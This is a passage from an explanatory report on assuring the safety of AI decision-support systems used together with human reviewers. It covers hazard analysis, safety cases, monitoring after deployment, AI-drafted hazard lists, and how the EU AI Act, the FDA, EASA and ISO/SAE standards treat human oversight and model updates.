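| Doctor gives no dose to a patient who needs one | The AI reads only coded diagnoses, and this patient's is in a typed note. The doctor takes its silence as an all-clear. | Show "not assessed" and "no treatment needed" differently |
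| Doctor gives the dose too late | The doctor waits for a recommendation while the system is busy. | Set a time after which the doctor decides without it |
| Doctor continues the drug for too long | The AI gives advice only on admission, and each new doctor assumes someone else has reviewed it. | Require a review date with every prescription |

An accuracy test could miss all four. In the first row, a tester who compared the AI's advice with the record available at the time would mark the advice correct. A better model would not help, because the problem comes from what the doctor believes the AI knows. But the analysis gives no probabilities and cannot prove that the list is complete.

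Small errors can also accumulate. If a patient's treatment takes 20 steps and each has a 1% chance of an error that nobody corrects, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 2,000 per step.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and here dependence reduces the risk. If the errors all fell on the same 1% of patients, only that 1% would experience any, though each would experience 20. The THERP handbook likewise notes that dependence makes failure less likely when every step has to succeed.

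### When the system's answers change

A conventional program that passes a test will normally pass it again if nothing has changed, but a non-deterministic system may fail. If such a system errs on 10% of runs for a certain patient, it has a 90% chance of passing one test and a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. A tester would need 29 runs without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate for that patient is below 10%. Repeat runs do not count as new cases in the 3/n rule, because 30,000 runs on one patient do not show how often the system errs on other patients.

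Developers of conventional safety-critical software trace each requirement to the lines of code that meet it. If a language model has to meet a requirement such as "never recommend a drug to which the patient is allergic", they cannot do this, because the model's behaviour comes from numbers learned in training. They can, however, write an ordinary program that blocks any recommended drug on the patient's allergy list, and trace the requirement to that program. This works only for rules that someone can state exactly, which excludes requirements such as "notice when the patient is getting worse".

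Updates create a bigger problem because test results apply only to the version tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many organisations build their systems on another company's model, which may change without notice. If a hospital makes 100 AI-advised decisions a day and the model changes every three months, each version lasts for about 9,000 decisions. Even with no serious errors in those decisions, the hospital could show only that the serious-error rate was below 1 in 3,000 before it had to start testing again.

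Repeating all the tests would be excessive if an update changed very little. A hospital could run the old and new versions of the AI on the same stored cases, find those where the advice differs, and retest doctors on those cases.

But an update can change how doctors behave even on cases where the advice stays the same. If a hospital assumes doctors will react as before, it is relying on a human response it hasn't tested, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

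### A safety case for the pair

No single test covers all of this, so developers in aviation, rail and nuclear power combine their evidence in a safety case. Lee and colleagues describe a common structure, which starts with a claim about the system that is either true or false. Developers back the claim with evidence, which consists of test results, records and other established facts, and give an argument for why that evidence supports it.

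In the blood thinner example, the main claim might be that doctors using version 4 of the system at one hospital give a seriously wrong dose in at most 3 of every 1,000 decisions. The sequential model divides this into claims that the hospital can check separately. All the numbers are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A. Doctors use the system only for adults on the wards where the hospital tested it | Software that gives no advice elsewhere, and usage logs | Patients change, and staff find workarounds |
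| B. The advice is seriously wrong in at most 1% of cases | Test on recent cases from the hospital, each run several times | Experts may disagree about the right dose |
| C. Doctors fail to correct at most 20% of that wrong advice | Real errors of this version, mixed into doctors' usual work | Few errors to test with, and doctors may suspect a test |
| D. When the advice is right, doctors give a seriously wrong dose in at most 0.1% of cases | Review of a random sample of prescriptions | Rare errors need a large sample |
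| E. Staff have dealt with the known hazards | The hazard analysis, and tests of each safeguard | Nobody can show that the list is complete |
| F. The other claims remain true | Fixed software version, monitoring and a rule for withdrawing the system | The supplier may change the model, and doctors' habits may change |

Claims B, C and D together support the number in the main claim:

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.003

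Separate claims let the hospital see where the risk comes from and what it has to retest. If a new version of the AI gives wrong advice in 2% of cases, for example, the total rises to 5 in 1,000 even if doctors correct the same share of it as before. But separate claims need more testing. Claim D alone needs 3,000 clean decisions, while 1,000 clean decisions by the pair would show the same 3 in 1,000 directly.

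Claim C is the weakest of the three. If the hospital collected 100 real errors and doctors failed to correct 12 of them, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be just under 20%, so the claim would barely pass. But the errors have to come from the version in use, and a good system makes few. The result also depends on which doctors took part and how busy they were. A policy stating that a doctor reviews every recommendation can't fill this gap, though developers may be tempted to use it that way, because it is evidence only that someone looks at the advice, not that they catch its errors.

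Claim B has a different difficulty when experts cannot agree on the right answer. Lee and colleagues explain that developers then tend to argue that the system is no worse than current practice. This is reasonable if someone has measured current practice, but often nobody has, and the baseline system may never have had a formal safety assessment.

A safety case for conventional machinery can stay much the same until the next design change. For AI, Lee and colleagues propose linking each claim to measurements from the system in use, so that the case changes with the evidence. Monitoring has the advantage of covering real patients and real workloads, but it cannot detect rare errors quickly. At 3 serious errors per 1,000 decisions, the hospital in the example would have about nine a month, or about 18 if the rate doubled. If staff discovered only one error in ten, they would see the monthly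 count rise from about one to about two, which could easily be chance. Twenty such hospitals that used the same version and pooled their reports would see a rise from about 18 to about 36, which is much less likely to be chance.

A single hospital can learn faster from events that are more common. If doctors normally change the recommended dose in 10% of cases, or 300 times a month, a rise to 390 would stand out. The advice may have become worse, the patients may have changed, or a group of new doctors may trust the system less, and the count alone would not show which. The hospital can still use the count to decide when to investigate, provided that someone has set in advance what size of change would trigger an investigation and what would make the hospital switch the system off.

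### When AI helps to write the safety case

Engineers now also use AI to draft hazard analyses, so the safety case itself may contain both human and AI errors. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites one study in which 64% of language models' answers about hazards contained useful information, and another in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for a System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

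Siddique worries most about hazards missing from a plausible AI draft. An engineer who starts from the draft may think only in its categories, spend most of their time checking what it contains, and doubt their own judgement when they find something the AI did not mention. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the work. Siddique calls the resulting loss a "competence shadow".

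The paper turns these four effects into a formula. In its hypothetical example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. For the hazards the AI missed, the four effects multiply the engineer's 85% detection rate by 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which reduces it to 8.6%. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68% of hazards, which is worse than the engineer alone.

Siddique says that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety work. The comparison with other ways of working is also uneven, because the 68% assumes that managers cut the engineer's time by 40%, while the results for the other arrangements assume no cut. The table applies the paper's formulas with and without the cut.

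| Way of working | Hazards found with full time | Hazards found with 40% less time |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% | 51% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% | 85% |
| One engineer does the analysis, AI only formats and cross-references | 84% | 50% |
| One engineer works first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% | 67% |

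The engineer should work first when they have the full time, because the order then matters a great deal, but it makes almost no difference when they have 40% less time. In that shorter time, reviewing an AI draft is much better than working alone, which may be why the method appeals to managers who have already shortened the schedule. But no arrangement with a single engineer makes up for the lost time.

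Removing the AI from the formula lowers the 88% result by less than 0.2 percentage points, because three engineers working separately find nearly every hazard outside the blind spots that everyone shares. The paper also states that reviewing a draft becomes as good as working alone once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but its own formula puts that threshold at 84%.

The numbers are therefore a poor estimate of the effect's size. The mechanism is more believable because radiologists have made similar omission errors, missing cancers that their software had not marked. The effect would be especially harmful if the same model drafted the hazard analysis and later advised the doctors, because the model might leave out the hazards it handles badly.

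Siddique points out that an assessor cannot tell from a finished list of hazards whether engineers reasoned them out or merely accepted them from an AI's draft, and recommends asking how the engineers produced each part. A company could also measure how often engineers who start from the AI's draft miss hazards that it omits. For a few decisions, some engineers could list the hazards before seeing the draft, and the company could count how many of those hazards the draft lacks. Other engineers could start from the draft, and the company could count how many of the missing hazards they find.

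## What laws and standards require

The weakest claim in the invented safety case was about how often doctors correct the system's errors. No major law or standard for safety-critical AI requires every developer to measure this. Some cover only the machine, while others require developers to make human oversight possible but not to show that it works. They also differ on how to treat output that varies or changes after an update, and on who is responsible when people rely on a system too much. In December 2026, many of the rules were still drafts or did not yet apply.

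### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main safety requirements to "high-risk" systems, including many used in medicine. It exempts systems used only for military purposes, so a European army could buy a targeting system that meets none of these requirements.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that providers must enable people to be aware of it.

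Awareness alone may achieve little. In Skitka and colleagues' cockpit experiments, telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors. A provider could argue that the word "effectively" requires only a clear display, a warning and a stop button. A regulator could reply that people who miss most of a system's errors are not overseeing it effectively. The Act does not settle this, because it sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch and no method of measuring that share. The technical standards that will support the Act could still settle it.

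Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera images. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Both people start from the match the system proposed, so a convincing false match could mislead them both even if they work independently.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider has to state the accuracy in the instructions. That figure covers only the system, so it is not enough to work out how often the human and the system together will be wrong. The article also requires consistent performance, but a language model that gets 90% of cases right on every run could arguably comply even if its answers to individual cases change between runs.

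The Act also allows systems that keep learning after sale if the provider guards against feedback loops, in which a system's biased output becomes its future input. A provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must have it assessed again, unless the original assessment covered the change.

The EU AI Act splits responsibility for over-reliance between the provider, which must make human oversight possible, and the organisation using the system, which must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If a doctor follows wrong advice from the system, the provider can cite its warnings and the hospital can cite its training course, but the Act does not specify which of them must compensate the patient.

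None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The 2027 date would normally apply to a tool that sorts emergency patients by urgency, and the 2028 date to software that reads mammograms, because EU law treats it as a medical device.

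According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, lawmakers postponed the duties so that the necessary standards would be ready first. That concern is reasonable because much depends on what "effectively" means, but hospitals are already using these systems.

### Medical software in the United States

American law exempts some decision support from the rules for medical devices, on the grounds that a clinician can check it. Under a law passed in 2016, software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

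1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The conditions are law, but the guidance is not binding.

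Mammography software fails the first condition, so it is a device. A program that suggests cholesterol drugs based on a patient's records may be exempt.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what data it uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also show what is missing or unexpected in the patient's own data. This could help with hazards like the out-of-date blood test in the blood thinner example.

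But the condition requires only that clinicians be able to carry out a review, whether or not they do. In its guidance, the FDA describes automation bias, including errors of omission, but tells developers only that they may need usability testing "in some cases". The students in the cockpit simulation followed most of the wrong instructions, although they too could have checked every one.

The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. It considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for advice on a critical, time-sensitive decision, so it still treats software for such decisions as a medical device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts, but the FDA would regulate the same program if it predicted events within the next 24 hours.

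This rule is sensible, given how little the Patriot crew could check in a minute. However, Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The rule also depends on the kind of decision, not on the clinician's workload, though a doctor with a full waiting room may spend only seconds on advice about a routine prescription.

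The FDA treats a list of options as support for a clinician's judgement and a specific directive as a replacement for it, unless only one option is clinically appropriate. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice more often when they saw a list of diagnoses than when they saw a single one. This gives some reason to doubt that lists protect judgement, though only a few cases had wrong advice.

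Software that fails one of the conditions for exemption can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device. The agency then sometimes expects evidence of how well clinicians perform with the software. For software that helps radiologists both detect and diagnose suspicious findings, a federal regulation requires the maker to assess whether it improves the radiologists' performance. The maker may do this with a reader study, in which radiologists read cases with and without the software. The average result can hide the fact that some readers did worse on some cases with the software, as the British study of 50 readers showed. But a reader study is still more evidence than the maker of an exempt program has to provide, even if that program uses a language model whose errors are harder to predict.

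#### Planned and unplanned changes

A company that wants to keep improving a device can submit a plan for the changes with its original application. Under the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and what effect they will have. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the FDA has cleared or approved the device, the company can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one.

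A company might plan to retrain its mammography software on images from a new scanner and release the new version only if it misses no more cancers than the old one. If the company tests only the software, it assumes that radiologists will respond to the new version as they did to the old one.

Such a plan also works only if the company controls its model rather than relying on a supplier's. The FDA raised this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device, no matter who supplied the model. The FDA asked how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for instance through contracts or technical controls.

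The paper proposes judging risk by how strongly the software directs an action and what happens if someone relies on an incorrect output. This accounts for how much harm over-reliance could do, but not how likely it is. The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for close monitoring afterwards. That may work for common errors, but monitoring is slow to reveal rare ones.

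The discussion paper is less formal than draft guidance. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance years later. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which gives broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, is still a draft.

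The exemption is based on the idea that clinicians rely on their own judgement, so a clinician who followed wrong advice is in a weak legal position. However, the FDA does not decide who pays when a patient is harmed.

### Aviation

Aviation regulators have been more explicit that a human check needs supporting evidence, though most of their rules for AI are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

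EASA also suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but should need it if people rely on the output without such a check. This is a good rule as long as the checker reaches an answer before seeing the AI's.

EASA published its first formal proposal in November 2025, partly to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. It covers Levels 1 and 2, including human factors. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes it as a general framework, which a second proposal would write into the rules for each part of aviation. The first proposal includes systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in unlabelled data, but leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) for later. EASA (2026)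 addressed reinforcement learning and Level 3 in a separate concept paper, open for comment until August.

EASA's proposal does not permit AI systems to keep learning during operations in certified environments, the agency told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Developers would have to retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process.

#### The engineering standard

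The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Engineers would use it to show that a machine-learning component is fit for use in an aircraft or in air traffic control.

Existing methods of measuring test coverage do not work well for neural networks. Engineers normally check that their tests have exercised every part of a program. But Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a neural network to some degree. A single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs.

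The standard's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

The draft presented in 2025 covers only models that learned from labelled examples before deployment and do not change in use. It also covers components only up to assurance level C, which corresponds to a "major" failure. Aviation assurance levels run from A, for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for parts with no effect on safety. The draft does not cover human factors, which are the subject of a separate EUROCAE report that is also a draft.

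The exclusion of human factors weakens the limit at level C. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS depended on the company's assumptions about pilots. If engineers make similar mistaken assumptions about an AI component, it could fall within the standard's limit when it should not. Other certification rules cover cockpit design and crew error, so someone should examine the pilots' response, but an engineer who followed only this standard would not.

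The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is starting with individual applications instead of a general rulebook. One early case is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose it because the risk was low. It is a level D function, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA also sponsored *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), which addresses the human side of AI in air traffic systems.

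Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's principle that accountability must rest with a system's designers and developers, not the AI. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that human operators should be the sole decision-makers and always bear ultimate responsibility. The two views conflict when a pilot with little time follows wrong advice from the system. Holding pilots responsible is fair only if they can understand and check what the system does, which the association also demands.

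### Industrial and road-vehicle standards

Standards for functional safety cover equipment that has to work correctly to prevent harm, such as a sensor that stops a machine when someone's hand is too close. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes methods for using AI in such equipment but sets no requirements. A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements, guidance and worked examples. The examples were still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

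The scope of the ISO/IEC series covers all types of AI, with details on machine learning. It lists AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. It does not list AI that advises a person who makes the final decision. A plant could still count the operator's response as a safeguard in its wider safety case, under limits such as the factor of ten that British regulators apply.

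ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, such as those that recognise pedestrians, and includes measures for after the vehicle is on the road. It leaves drivers mostly to two older standards. ISO 21448 requires makers to consider foreseeable misuse, which includes drivers trusting the system too much. Under ISO 26262, which covers electrical and electronic faults, engineers estimate how many drivers could avoid harm after a fault. The requirements are usually less strict if at least 90% could, and less strict still if at least 99% could.

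Unlike most AI rules, ISO 26262 therefore makes the credit for human correction depend on how well people perform. But the evidence it accepts can be weak. An annex suggests that 20 successes by 20 test drivers can support the 90% rating. By the 3/n rule, that result shows with 95% confidence only that at least about 85% of drivers would cope. Test drivers may also be more alert than someone as used to the system as the Tempe operator was.

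### The dispute over mandatory oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 40 policies and argues that people cannot perform the oversight those policies require. As a result, he argues, a rule that treats a human reviewer as a safeguard can let an agency adopt a flawed system that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject. The agency and the vendor can then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

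*The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Green, 2021) extends the criticism to rules that ask for "meaningful" involvement. One practical reason is lack of time. Green told the Financial Times that reviewers often have tight schedules and many cases (Hindi, 2025, *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too strong for safety-critical work in general. The radiologists in the knee MRI study rarely abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice, although they also rejected most of the correct advice that would have fixed their own errors. The policies Green studied concern government decisions, where reviewers may have less expertise and no independent view of the case. The second objection still applies, even if oversight sometimes works, whenever an organisation counts a human check as a safeguard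 without knowing how many errors it catches.

Defenders of mandatory oversight reply that, besides catching errors, it provides accountability, since nobody can question or discipline an algorithm, and lets people challenge decisions about them. EU data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the result. Someone wrongly refused a benefit can explain a fact the algorithm never had, and an official can reverse the decision. This has value even if the official is no more accurate than the algorithm overall.

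The reply is convincing for reversible decisions but much weaker for a missile launch or a fatal dose, where an appeal comes too late. It also does not justify having a person approve every output, because an official who hears appeals could serve the same purpose. Holding a reviewer accountable is fair only if they had the time and information to catch the error, and Elish calls a reviewer who is blamed without them a "moral crumple zone".

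Lawmakers could separate these purposes by requiring a named person who can explain and reverse a decision, but letting developers count that person as a safety measure only if they have evidence that this oversight works. Under Green's similar proposal, agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all, show empirical evidence for any human oversight they rely on, and submit both to public review before adopting the system.

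Such a rule would need an agreed way of testing. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society has proposed an American standard for this, described in *Human-AI Systems Test & Evaluation (HAISTE)* (2025). The standard would cover how an AI system affects people's performance and how well the person and the system perform together.

Developers could object that these tests are expensive, that good systems make few errors to test with, and that results from one hospital may not hold in another. A strict requirement could also block a tool that would save lives, while no one measures the errors of unaided doctors. These are good reasons to require less evidence when the stakes are low and to compare the human and AI together with current practice instead of perfection, but they don't justify assuming that a reviewer catches errors. A developer that cannot afford to measure human correction can leave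 it out of its safety case and show that the system is safe enough without it.

### The position in December 2026

| Rules | Status | Tests of person and machine together | Variable or updated output | Responsibility for over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, but high-risk duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | No explicit duty, though oversight must be effective | Performance must stay consistent, and unplanned major changes need a new assessment | Provider enables awareness, and the organisation using the system assigns competent people |
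| FDA, exempt decision support | Final guidance | Usability tests "in some cases" | Outside the device rules | Clinician relies on own judgement |
| FDA, devices | Final guidance on planned changes, discussion paper on generative AI | Makers of some image software must assess its effect on readers | Company can make changes covered by its plan | Maker evaluates the device, and courts decide liability |
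| EASA | Proposals | Human role must be realistic and workable | No learning in operation, and controlled updates | Not settled |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Outside its scope | Only fixed models trained on labelled examples, up to level C | Outside its scope |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Draft as of April 2026 | Advice to a person is not in the listed scope | Covers all types of AI | Not in the listed scope |
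| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Left mostly to ISO 26262, which rates drivers' ability to avoid harm | Includes measures during operation | Maker considers foreseeable misuse under ISO 21448 |
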